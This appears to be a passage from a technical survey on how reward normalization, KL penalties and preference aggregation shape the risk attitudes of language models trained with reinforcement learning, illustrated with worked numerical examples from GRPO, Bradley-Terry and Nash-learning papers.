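The parameter β now controls the attitude to risk as well as the distance from the starting model. With β = 10, the optimistic and pessimistic values are about 1.05 and 0.95, close to the average. With β = 0.1, they are about 1.93 and 0.07, close to the best and worst outcomes. Doubling all rewards would make the optimistic agent seek more risk and the pessimistic agent avoid more, whereas under a penalty on actions it does not change which gamble an agent prefers.

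*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes how the optimistic formula arises when a researcher treats finding a policy as statistical inference. The researcher assumes that the agent behaved optimally and infers which actions it probably took. In a random environment, this assumption also implies that the agent was probably lucky. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the agent then plans as if it could influence chance events. In the example, it acts as if the reward of 2 had a probability of 88% instead of 50%.

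Levine removes the optimism by holding the environment's probabilities fixed during the inference. Those probabilities then cancel out of the KL divergence, which leaves a penalty on the actions alone, and the agent values each action at its expected reward. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent's actions and the environment's transitions separate penalties. When the transitions are fixed, the agent is risk-neutral in reward. If it can plan for better transitions, subject to a penalty, it seeks risk, and if it must plan for worse ones, it avoids risk. In a deterministic environment, there are no other transitions to plan for, so the difference disappears.

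When a reward model scores a chatbot's finished answer, the only randomness is in the policy's choice of words. Weighting answers by exp(r/β) is then the correct solution of the ordinary objective and doesn't make the policy risk-seeking. An agent that uses tools or browses websites also faces events outside its control. *Agentic Monte Carlo* applies the formula to whole trajectories, and its proof assumes the policy can choose any distribution over them. That assumption fails if a website sometimes fails at random, because matching the formula exactly would require good outcomes to happen more often than the agent can make them happen.

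The same choice arises when the reward itself is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) considers a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible rewards, for example because several reward models disagree. Treating the problem as inference leads to the optimistic formula, which raises the value of answers whose rewards are uncertain. Protecting against errors in the reward leads to the pessimistic formula. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the optimistic value is the mean plus the variance divided by 2β, and the pessimistic value is the mean minus the same amount.

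Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic value as a defence against exploiting the reward model's errors, with β taken from the KL penalty. Reusing β saves the developer from tuning another number, but Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the penalty and the degree of pessimism need not share a value. With a mean reward of 1 and a variance of 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 changes the pessimistic value from 0.5 to −4. A developer who lowered β only to let the policy move further from the starting model would also make it much more cautious about uncertain answers.

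Some developers want the optimistic attitude during training. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a risk-seeking objective so that a model keeps trying unusual approaches to hard problems. Stronger risk seeking typically raised the share of training problems the model solved. A failed attempt at a training problem does little harm, so approaches that will probably fail are still worth trying, but the same attitude could be harmful in an agent whose failures have consequences.

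## Reward normalization during training

Training programs often shift and rescale rewards before using them, so that a few large numbers don't make the updates erratic. Some of these adjustments change which gambles the trained system takes. The effect depends on whether the shift and scale are the same for all the data or vary between prompts or between small samples of answers.

### Shifts, scales and clips

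Subtracting 3 from every reward and halving the result changes only the zero point and the unit, so it doesn't affect an agent's choices between gambles. If training includes a KL penalty, the halving also keeps the policy closer to the starting model, as doubling the penalty's coefficient β would.

Adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards is also harmless, but rescaling each prompt's rewards by a different factor is not, because the prompts then no longer share a unit. Suppose a developer had measured how much the doctor in the earlier example values a better dose answer and how much the speechwriter values a better wedding speech, and had built these values into the rewards. Dividing each prompt's rewards by their own spread would make the two improvements equally large, so the measured difference between them would be lost.

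Clipping replaces every reward beyond a limit with the limit itself. NVIDIA's *nemo rl.algorithms.grpo*, the documentation of a current training library, lists linear reward scaling with such a limit among its options. Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one with a 99% chance of a reward of 1 and a 1% chance of −1,000. The risky action has an expected reward of 0.99 − 10, or −9.01. If the developer clips rewards at −10, the expected reward becomes 0.99 − 0.10, or 0.89, and the agent should take the risk. Any lower limit closer to zero than −99 has this effect. An upper limit has the opposite effect and makes the agent turn down actions with a small chance of a large reward. A reward model can also understate a disaster because its scores saturate, but in this example the reward was accurate until the developer clipped it.

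### Pass/fail rewards and the arcsine objective

GRPO scales rewards separately for each prompt. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each answer an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation),

where the mean and standard deviation come from the group's own rewards. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

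The effect is easiest to derive when a program marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0). Let p be the policy's success rate on a prompt. The rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Write ∇ for the direction in the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. For a large group, the average update on the prompt is

E[(r − p) / √(p(1 − p)) · ∇ log π(y)] = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

The subtracted p drops out because the probabilities of all answers always sum to 1. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the right-hand side equals ∇(2 arcsin √p). GRPO therefore maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p.

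*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this objective and those of several other methods. REINFORCE, the oldest of them, uses the plain reward and maximizes p. Rejection sampling, which trains the model only on its own correct answers, maximizes approximately ln p. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation gives a function close to the log-odds.

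These curves differ in how they treat uneven success across prompts. Suppose a policy succeeds 5% of the time on one prompt and 45% on another. A policy with the same success rate on both prompts could score equally well, and the third column of the table gives that rate for each objective. The last column does the same for success rates of 55% and 95%.

| Method | Objective for each prompt | 5% and 45% | 55% and 95% |
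|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected reward | p | 25% | 75% |
| GRPO | 2 arcsin √p | 21.4% | 78.6% |
| Division by the variance | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| Rejection sampling | ln p | 15% | 72.3% |

The arcsine curve flattens as the success rate p rises to 0.5 and steepens after that. Uneven success rates across prompts therefore lower GRPO's objective when the rates are below one half and raise it when they are above. The logarithm keeps flattening as p rises, so rejection sampling always favours even success rates. GRPO's switch at 50% comes from the standard deviation of a pass/fail reward, which is largest at that point, not from a deliberate choice about risk.

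For a single prompt, every rising curve favours a higher success rate, so the choice of curve does not change which policy is best. Davis and Recht add that a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under every curve, a correct answer every time. The choice matters when raising the success rate on some prompts lowers it on others, and it also affects how training reaches its end point. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of the curves to plain p.

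The arcsine formula also assumes large groups, but the conventional sizes are 8 or 16, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026). The paper derives the exact update for a group in which k of G answers are correct. GRPO takes the average direction that favours the correct answers, subtracts the average direction that favours the incorrect ones, and multiplies the difference by √(k(G − k))/G. This multiplier is zero when the answers are all correct or all incorrect. At a success rate of 5%, that happens in about two thirds of groups of eight, which cancels much of the extra weight that the arcsine curve gives to hard prompts. In the large-group formula, one percentage point of success at 5% counts 2.3 times as much as one at 50%. With eight answers, Bay and Yearick's figures imply a ratio of only about 1.3.

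A similar selection effect distorts the advantages. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, any group of eight answers that includes both correct and wrong ones is at least 12.5% correct, so correct answers look more common than they are. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

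*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the division as favouring prompts that are almost decided over those that split the group evenly. Bay and Yearick's formula supports a weaker claim, that the division reduces the advantage of even splits but doesn't reverse it. Without the division, a group that splits four to four has a multiplier of 0.25 and one that splits seven to one has 0.11, a ratio of 2.3. With the division, the multipliers are 0.50 and 0.33, a ratio of 1.5.

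Bay and Yearick also estimated the size of the shift on about 216,000 mathematics problems, using success rates measured with an older Llama model. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would get 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%. The simulated policy had one adjustable number per problem, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show what happens when problems interfere with one another inside a language model.

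The curve also complicates the KL penalty. With ordinary rewards, a developer can subtract the penalty from the reward or add it to the loss separately, and the objective is the same. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the two methods are not equivalent under GRPO. Subtracting the penalty before normalizing changes the group's mean and standard deviation, so the objective is no longer the arcsine function minus the penalty. They recommend adding the penalty after computing the advantages.

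### Small differences at full size

Scores from a reward model can take any value, so the spread within a group can be tiny. Suppose eight answers are equally good and their scores differ by about 0.01 because of the reward model's errors. Dividing by the spread makes typical advantages around 1, the same as for a prompt whose answers differ by several units. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for Bradley-Terry rewards and reports that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy. The division had little effect on mathematics problems with exact pass/fail rewards.

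Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty on prompts where the rewards are close together. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 0.01. With β = 0.1, the best policy for the raw rewards multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(0.1), or about 1.1. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the normalized rewards are 2 apart. If that scale stays fixed, the best policy for the normalized rewards multiplies the odds by exp(20), or nearly 500 million, so it almost always gives the better answer.

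In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) found a case where this magnification ruined training. The agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. They also received a small reward for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Its coefficient was 0.1, so it could add at most 0.1 per task. But when every attempt in a group failed, the rewards for success were all equal, and the small reward could supply most of the remaining spread. If it dominates the spread, its coefficient scales the standard deviation by the same factor as the reward itself, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient.

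Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the success rate fell to 1% or less in all three runs. Prediction accuracy approached 100% across the collapsed household runs. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored success to the level of training without the extra reward. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and one kind of auxiliary reward, but the cancellation follows from algebra and doesn't depend on the model. Under GRPO, a developer therefore can't rely on making a reward small to make it unimportant.

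### One outlier in a group of eight

When a group contains an extreme reward, the division has the opposite effect and shrinks it. The advantages in a group add up to 0, and their squares add up to G. If one answer has advantage a, the others must add up to −a, so their squares add up to at least a²/(G − 1). Therefore

a² + a²/(G − 1) ≤ G, which gives |a| ≤ √(G − 1).

With eight answers, the limit is √7, or 2.65 standard deviations. A loss of a thousand and a loss of a million both end up next to it. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. The limit is then (G − 1)/√G, or 2.47.)

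Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove the limit and point out that the differences between all the other answers' advantages shrink towards zero as the outlier grows. If one answer in eight has a reward of −1,000, the advantages of answers with rewards of 0 and 1 differ by only 0.003. They propose a more robust measure of the group's centre and a curve that flattens large deviations. Their method improved results on mathematics, summarization and tool use. However, they treat extreme rewards as contamination. If an extreme reward reflects a real disaster, their method protects the comparison between ordinary answers but still limits how much the disaster counts.

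The loss of information is clearest in the smallest possible group, which has two answers. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) observe in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* that the better answer then always has an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1. Training therefore uses only the ranking, and the distance between the reward model's scores has no effect, whether or not it is accurate. Suppose an agent chooses between outcome B and a gamble between a worse outcome A and a better outcome C. If it is trained in groups of two, it will learn to take the gamble whenever the chance of C is above 50%, however close B is in value to A or C.

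Vojnovic and Yun find that, with very large groups, GRPO maximizes the expected reward divided by the reward's standard deviation. This resembles the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to favor steady returns. But in GRPO the standard deviation comes from the previous policy and stays fixed during the update, so reducing it doesn't improve the objective. For a single prompt, the update therefore points in the same direction as it would for plain expected reward, and the agent remains risk-neutral in reward.

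Groups used in practice fall between these extremes. In the earlier example, the risky action usually gains 1 but loses 1,000 one time in a hundred. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of choosing the risky action, and starts by choosing that action half the time. Each sampled choice then contributes its advantage multiplied by ½ if it was risky or −½ if it was safe. The update is the average of these contributions multiplied by the step size. The table gives the average update for groups of eight with a step size of 1. Positive numbers make the risky action more likely.

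| | Groups without a disaster (96%) | Groups with a disaster (4%) | Expected update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean only | +0.22 | −55 | −1.97 |
| Subtract the mean and divide | +0.46 | −0.17 | +0.44 |

Without the division, a rare, enormous correction outweighs many small steps in the wrong direction. The division leaves the small steps at full size but cuts the correction by a factor of more than 300, so training reinforces an action that loses 9.01 on average. The expected update keeps the same sign as long as the policy sometimes takes each action, so the policy drifts towards taking the risk every time. Making the disaster a thousand times worse would hardly change the +0.44.

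The expected update has the right sign only when groups are so large that nearly every one contains a disaster, because the standard deviation is then similar from group to group and acts like a common scale. In this example, with the policy at even odds, the expected update turns negative at about 560 samples per group, when 94% of groups contain at least one disaster. For extremely large groups, it settles near −0.03.

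This reversal can't happen with pass/fail rewards, where the expected update always favours the action with the higher success rate. It requires at least three reward levels, such as a small gain, nothing and a large loss. It also depends on chance events that the policy doesn't control, so it matters more for an agent that acts in the world than for a chatbot whose reward depends only on its finished text.

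### Overconfident predictions

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found a closely related reversal in an experiment. They trained models to state the probability of an event, using data that recorded only whether it happened. A model that stated a probability q received a reward of ln q if the event happened and ln(1 − q) if it didn't. The expected reward is highest when q is the true probability, so a policy that maximizes it should become well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely should happen.

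The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own true probability. A minimal model predicted a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. After training with GRPO, it predicted 1% for every category with a true probability below one half and 99% for every category above one half. In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. It trained on real laboratory results in groups of four, and the researchers tested it on genes whose activity was not reduced in any training example.

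The table shows the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. Neither RLOO nor PPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Training method | Artificial questions | Gene experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 |
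| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

All four methods predicted which outcome was more likely with about the same accuracy (75% on the artificial questions and 67% or 68% on the gene experiments), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

This happens because all the predictions in a group face the same outcome, and the two possible outcomes spread the rewards by different amounts. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and half of a group's predictions are 70% and half are 90%. The higher prediction earns 0.25 more if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't, so on average it earns about 0.15 less (0.7 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 1.10). Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes both gaps equal to 2. The higher prediction then earns 0.8 more on average (0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2), so training favours it.

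Overstating a probability thus usually brings a small gain and occasionally a large loss, like the risky action in the earlier example. The logarithm makes the loss large enough to deter overstatement, but the division removes that deterrent. As the policy becomes more confident, the gap between the two spreads widens, which strengthens the bias. Bereket and Leskovec calculated that a reward based on squared error would have a similar bias, though they didn't train models with one. They also tested whether the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far each update can change an answer's probability contributed to the problem, and found that it had no visible effect on calibration.

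This result is the strongest experimental evidence in this area, because one change to the algorithm removed the error in both settings. But it concerns stated probabilities, and the experiments did not measure whether the overconfident models also took worse gambles.

### Why developers divide, and what happens when they stop

The argument for dividing rewards by their standard deviation is that it makes training faster and steadier. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains the division as an automatic choice of step size. On a pass/fail prompt, the variance of the reward limits how sharply the success rate can curve as the model's parameters change. Training can therefore safely take larger steps when the variance is small, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes the steps larger. The paper proves that the division gives a better guarantee on the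 speed of convergence if the average standard deviation stays below 0.4, under simplifying assumptions that include exact gradients and prompts that don't interfere with each other.

In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, GRPO scored about 3 percentage points higher than the version without division on easier problems and 7 points higher on harder ones after 300 steps. The gap later narrowed but didn't close. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the methods' final results were too close to tell apart. Division therefore seems to help when prompts differ in difficulty, at least for pass/fail mathematics. Pass/fail rewards are also the kind for which division can't reverse a choice on a single prompt.

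*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), the best-known variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing by each question's standard deviation. According to the paper, that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by answer length, which had penalized long wrong answers less per token than short ones. In tests on mathematics, its main benefit was shorter wrong answers. Apart from the treatment of length, it differs from RLOO only by a constant factor of (G − 1)/G. DAPO, another popular variant, replaces groups whose answers all receive the same reward with new samples, but it keeps the division by the standard deviation, so it has the same limit on outliers as GRPO.

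The division is easy to turn off. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting for this in its widely used training library, and verl, another library, has one too. Hugging Face warns that the size of each update then depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards. In the worked example, a group with a disaster produces an update about 250 times as large as an ordinary one. Developers often cap the size of updates when they become erratic, but a cap can bring the original problem back. In the example, capping each group's update at about 5.4 would make the expected update favour the risky action again.

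Hugging Face also describes a compromise, which subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Training then divides by the same number for every prompt in a batch, which removes the arcsine curve. Outliers can still distort training if few prompts in the batch involve them. Suppose a batch contains 4,096 answers, of which one group of eight responds to the risky choice and the rest have pass/fail rewards with a standard deviation of 0.5. A disaster raises the batch's standard deviation from 0.5 to about 15.6, so training shrinks the correction about 31 times more than it shrinks updates from batches without a disaster. The expected update is about +0.28, so training still reinforces the risky action.

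A scale that the developer fixes in advance avoids this, because a disaster can't change it. Dividing every reward by 1,000 would keep the correct sign in the example, but it would also reduce the difference between an ordinary good answer and an ordinary bad one to 0.001. With the same step size, the model would then learn very slowly from everything except disasters.

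## Combining people, objectives and reward models

A fixed scale preserves the distances between one reward's scores, but the reward used in training usually combines several sources. The reward model merges the labels of many annotators, developers add up scores for several objectives, and some pool several reward models. The rule for combining them is another source of the system's attitude to risk, because it determines how much a very bad result counts when it affects only a few people or one objective, or when only one reward model scores it badly.

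### One reward for people who disagree

Developers usually pool annotators' labels without telling the reward model who gave each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels ranks answers by their Borda count. This measure, named after a voting rule, is the average chance that an answer beats another answer in the pooled data.

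At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, must equal the observed average. Otherwise, raising or lowering that answer's reward would improve the fit. The predicted average rises with the reward, so the answer that wins more often on average gets the higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give every answer any value. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equality between predicted and observed averages to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. They also point out that a less flexible reward model can do worse than the Borda count, and can even rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less.

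Suppose a chatbot can keep its current answer or switch to a new one. The switch raises utility by 1 for 80% of users and lowers it by 10 for the other 20%. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the switch does more harm than good. But if everyone labels without error, the new answer wins 80% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 higher than the current answer's. If the minority lost 1,000 instead of 10, the average change would be −199.2, but the learned gap would still be 1.39.

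Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, in which a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

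Annotators' mistakes reduce the problem but don't remove it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) studies two groups like these but adds Bradley-Terry noise to each person's choices. With this noise, the people in the 80/20 example who gain 1 pick the new answer only 73% of the time, while those who lose 10 almost never pick it. The new answer still wins 58% of comparisons overall, so its learned reward is 0.34 above the old answer's. Making the minority's loss larger hardly changes that.

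### A gamble on who is asking

If a chatbot doesn't know which group a user belongs to, switching to the new answer is a gamble with an 80% chance of a gain of 1 and a 20% chance of a loss of 10. An agent that is risk-neutral in utility would refuse it. The learned reward is nevertheless higher for the new answer, as it would be for any switch that benefited more than half of the users, because with two answers and error-free labels the reward ranking depends only on the chance of a loss.

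The rule ignores how much the minority gains or loses, so it is neither consistently risk averse nor consistently risk seeking. Compared with maximizing average utility, it accepts too much risk when there is a small chance of a large loss. But it would also reject an option that gave 20% of users a gain of 10 and the other 80% a loss of 1, which looks overcautious because the average change would be +1.2.

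When the pool contains more than two answers, the Borda count reflects some information about the size of each person's loss, but distorts it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count equals the share of the pool that a person ranks below it, averaged over people. When one answer replaces another, a person's loss therefore counts according to how many other answers lie between the two in that person's ranking. Since this share can fall by at most 1, an extreme loss counts for less than it does in an average of utilities.

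The number of answers in between depends on how the developer samples them. Suppose the pool contains several slightly worse copies of the present answer. Everyone ranks these copies below the present answer, but the majority ranks them below the new answer and the minority ranks them above it. Without the copies, the new answer wins 80% of its comparisons and the present one wins 20%. With four copies, the new answer still wins 80%, but the present answer wins 84% and gets the higher reward, so the system now declines the gamble even though nobody's preferences have changed.

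Halpern and colleagues consider near-copies a particular concern for language models, which often produce the same answer in different words. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to an answer when the pool contains many similar ones. The developer must then decide which answers count as similar, and this decision can also change the learned attitude to risk.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order of average utility when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, with a mild further condition. They also prove that no method can recover the order of average utility from such comparisons in every population.

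Aouad and colleagues replace the independence condition with a symmetry condition. If people's utilities for each answer are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Their method therefore trains the reward model to agree with the majority on as many pairs as possible. In tests on simulated people modelled on real users, where symmetry was not guaranteed, the method reduced disagreement with the population's true average preferences from 12% to 8%. However, the utilities in the 80/20 example are far from symmetric, so this method would also choose the harmful switch.

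The same paper explains how standard training discounts strong preferences. When the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, each person's utilities get a weight equal to the average variance of that person's choices. Someone who picks an answer 50% of the time has a variance of 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time. (The paper concludes that people with extremely strong preferences have no influence in the limit. Its formula implies instead that their influence levels off, because the weight falls only as fast as their utilities grow.)

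### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. One version fits a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that answer a beats answer b is then

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced rewards. In both, a wide distribution indicates that people, or the standards they apply, disagree about the answer.

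The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons. In half of them, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't show which question the annotators had answered. The test used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmfully, each paired with one safe and one harmful answer. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful answer higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which it scores the annotators' choice higher.

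| Reward model | Trained on | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced rewards, mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced rewards, 1st percentile | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

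Scoring each answer by the first percentile of its distribution is a risk-averse rule, because the score reflects how good the answer is under an unfavourable judgement. It cut the jailbreak rate by a third in one version and by more than half in the other, with little or no loss of accuracy. The distributions alone didn't help, since scoring by their means did worse than the standard model. The test measured only which answers the reward models scored higher, not what a chatbot trained on them would write.

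The rule works here because annotators who judge by helpfulness and annotators who judge by harmlessness disagree sharply about harmful answers. It would also reject the switch in the 80/20 example. If the present answer has no spread, an 80% win rate puts the new answer's mean 0.84 standard deviations above it, so the new answer's first percentile, 2.33 standard deviations below that mean, is worse than the present answer. But the rule would still reject the switch if the minority lost only 0.1, even though switching would then raise average utility by 0.78. With a normal distribution and no spread in the present answer, the rule accepts a new answer only if more than 99% of people prefer it. This makes it extremely cautious about any disagreement, and it still doesn't measure how much the minority loses.

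### How much average utility comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by comparing the trained policy with the best policy a developer could choose if they knew everyone's utilities. They define distortion as the best policy's average utility divided by the trained policy's, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility that was possible.

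Their model gives every user utilities between 0 and 1 and lets each user choose with Bradley-Terry noise, where c again stands for the annotators' consistency. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (c/2) · (1 + e⁻ᶜ) / (1 − e⁻ᶜ),

even with unlimited users. Ordinary RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at most D², and for large c it can be at least about c, or twice the unavoidable minimum.

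| Consistency c | Chance of preferring an answer worth 1 to one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee, D | Upper bound for RLHF, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable annotators make the guarantee worse, because their mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they feel. The proof of the lower bound uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose c = 5 and 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets 0.01 from each of the other answers and nothing from the special one. The minority's strong preference then balances the majority's weak one, so votes split evenly on every pair of answers. The data therefore can't distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times theirs.

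A limit on KL divergence can make RLHF much worse. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons set one of two rare answers against a popular third answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model therefore ranks the two rare answers by how often each beats the popular one. A tiny minority that loves one rare answer can decide this ranking, even though the majority benefits modestly from the other. The KL limit keeps the policy away from the popular answer, so training has to favor one of the rare ones, and it wrongly picks the one the minority loves. Distortion in such cases grows exponentially with c, and if the developer samples the two answers in a pair jointly instead of independently, no bound based on c holds.

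Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible guarantee, D, with or without the KL limit. It looks for a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against every other policy within the limit, rather than fitting a single reward. The guarantee is still weak when stakes are very unequal. In the 80/20 example with a loss of 1,000, scaling all utilities to between 0 and 1 shrinks the majority's gain to 0.001. For the majority to choose the new answer 95% of the time, c must be about 2,900, which makes D about 1,500.

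Some of this loss comes from giving everyone the same policy. If a chatbot in the 80/20 example had access to each user's group, it could give the new answer only to those who benefit, and the average change would be +0.8. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to chatbots with access to users' group memberships. The method achieves D for every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, versus 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. For groups whose members share a favourite answer, the guarantee approaches 1, because group membership then removes most of the uncertainty about which answer a user prefers.

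### Sums, products and minimums

A developer who learns a separate reward for each person or group can choose openly how to combine them. The utilitarian rule maximizes the average of everyone's utility, maximin maximizes the utility of the worst-off person, and Nash welfare maximizes the product of the utilities. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The utilitarian rule ranks the two answers equally. Maximin and Nash welfare both rank the first higher, in the case of Nash welfare because 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1.

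The next table uses the earlier example of a switch that benefits 80% of users by 1. It shows the largest loss to the other 20% at which each rule still allows the switch.

| Rule | Largest tolerated loss |
|---|---|
| One Bradley-Terry reward, error-free labels | any loss |
| Utilitarian average | 4 |
| Nash welfare, everyone starts at 11 | 3.2 |
| Nash welfare, everyone starts at 5 | 2.6 |
| Maximin, everyone starts at the same level | 0 |

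For a system that doesn't know which person it is serving, each of these rules amounts to an attitude to risk in utility. The utilitarian rule is risk-neutral. Nash welfare is risk-averse, because maximizing a product is the same as maximizing the average logarithm, which rises more slowly as utility grows. Maximin is the most risk-averse rule possible, and under it a few people who would lose almost nothing can block a large benefit to everyone else. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes maximin for language models and applies it to groups. It also shows that fitting one reward to several groups already learns a weighted combination of their preferences, so a developer who does this is using a rule for combining them even without having chosen one.

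Intermediate rules are also possible. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) combines rewards with a formula whose parameter α runs from minus infinity to infinity. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) finds that, as the dataset grows, learning error shrinks at the same rate for the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules once each party has its own reward. There is therefore little statistical reason to prefer one of these rules over another.

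Learning those separate rewards requires more than one anonymous comparison per person. A 50% win rate can come from a population that is indifferent between two answers or from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, yet Nash welfare and maximin may treat these populations very differently. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person can be enough to identify the types of people in a population, under certain assumptions about its structure.

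*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) adds risk aversion directly to Nash learning. Its framework can replace the average over annotators, groups, prompts or competing answers with a measure that gives bad results more weight. For example, an answer that wins 50% of the time against every competitor has the same average as one that wins 90% of the time against half of them and 10% against the rest. Averaging only the worst half of the results gives 50% for the first answer and 10% for the second. In the paper's experiments, which focused mainly on risk over competing answers, safety improved without a statistically significant drop in the overall win rate. However, the method measures bad results by win probabilities, so it treats losing every comparison by a little the same as losing every comparison by a lot.

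### Whose stakes count

Adding or comparing people's utilities requires a common scale. Choices and rankings don't provide one, because each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility has its own arbitrary zero point and unit. Only the choice of units affects how the utilitarian sum ranks options, only the choice of zero points affects how Nash welfare ranks them, and both choices affect how maximin ranks them. The Nash welfare row in the table therefore changes with the starting level.

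In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for summing people's utilities. If every person and the decision-maker satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and the decision-maker agrees with the people whenever they are unanimous, then the decision-maker's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Aouad and colleagues cite this result to support using average utility as the goal. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, though, so a developer still has to decide how much each person's stakes count.

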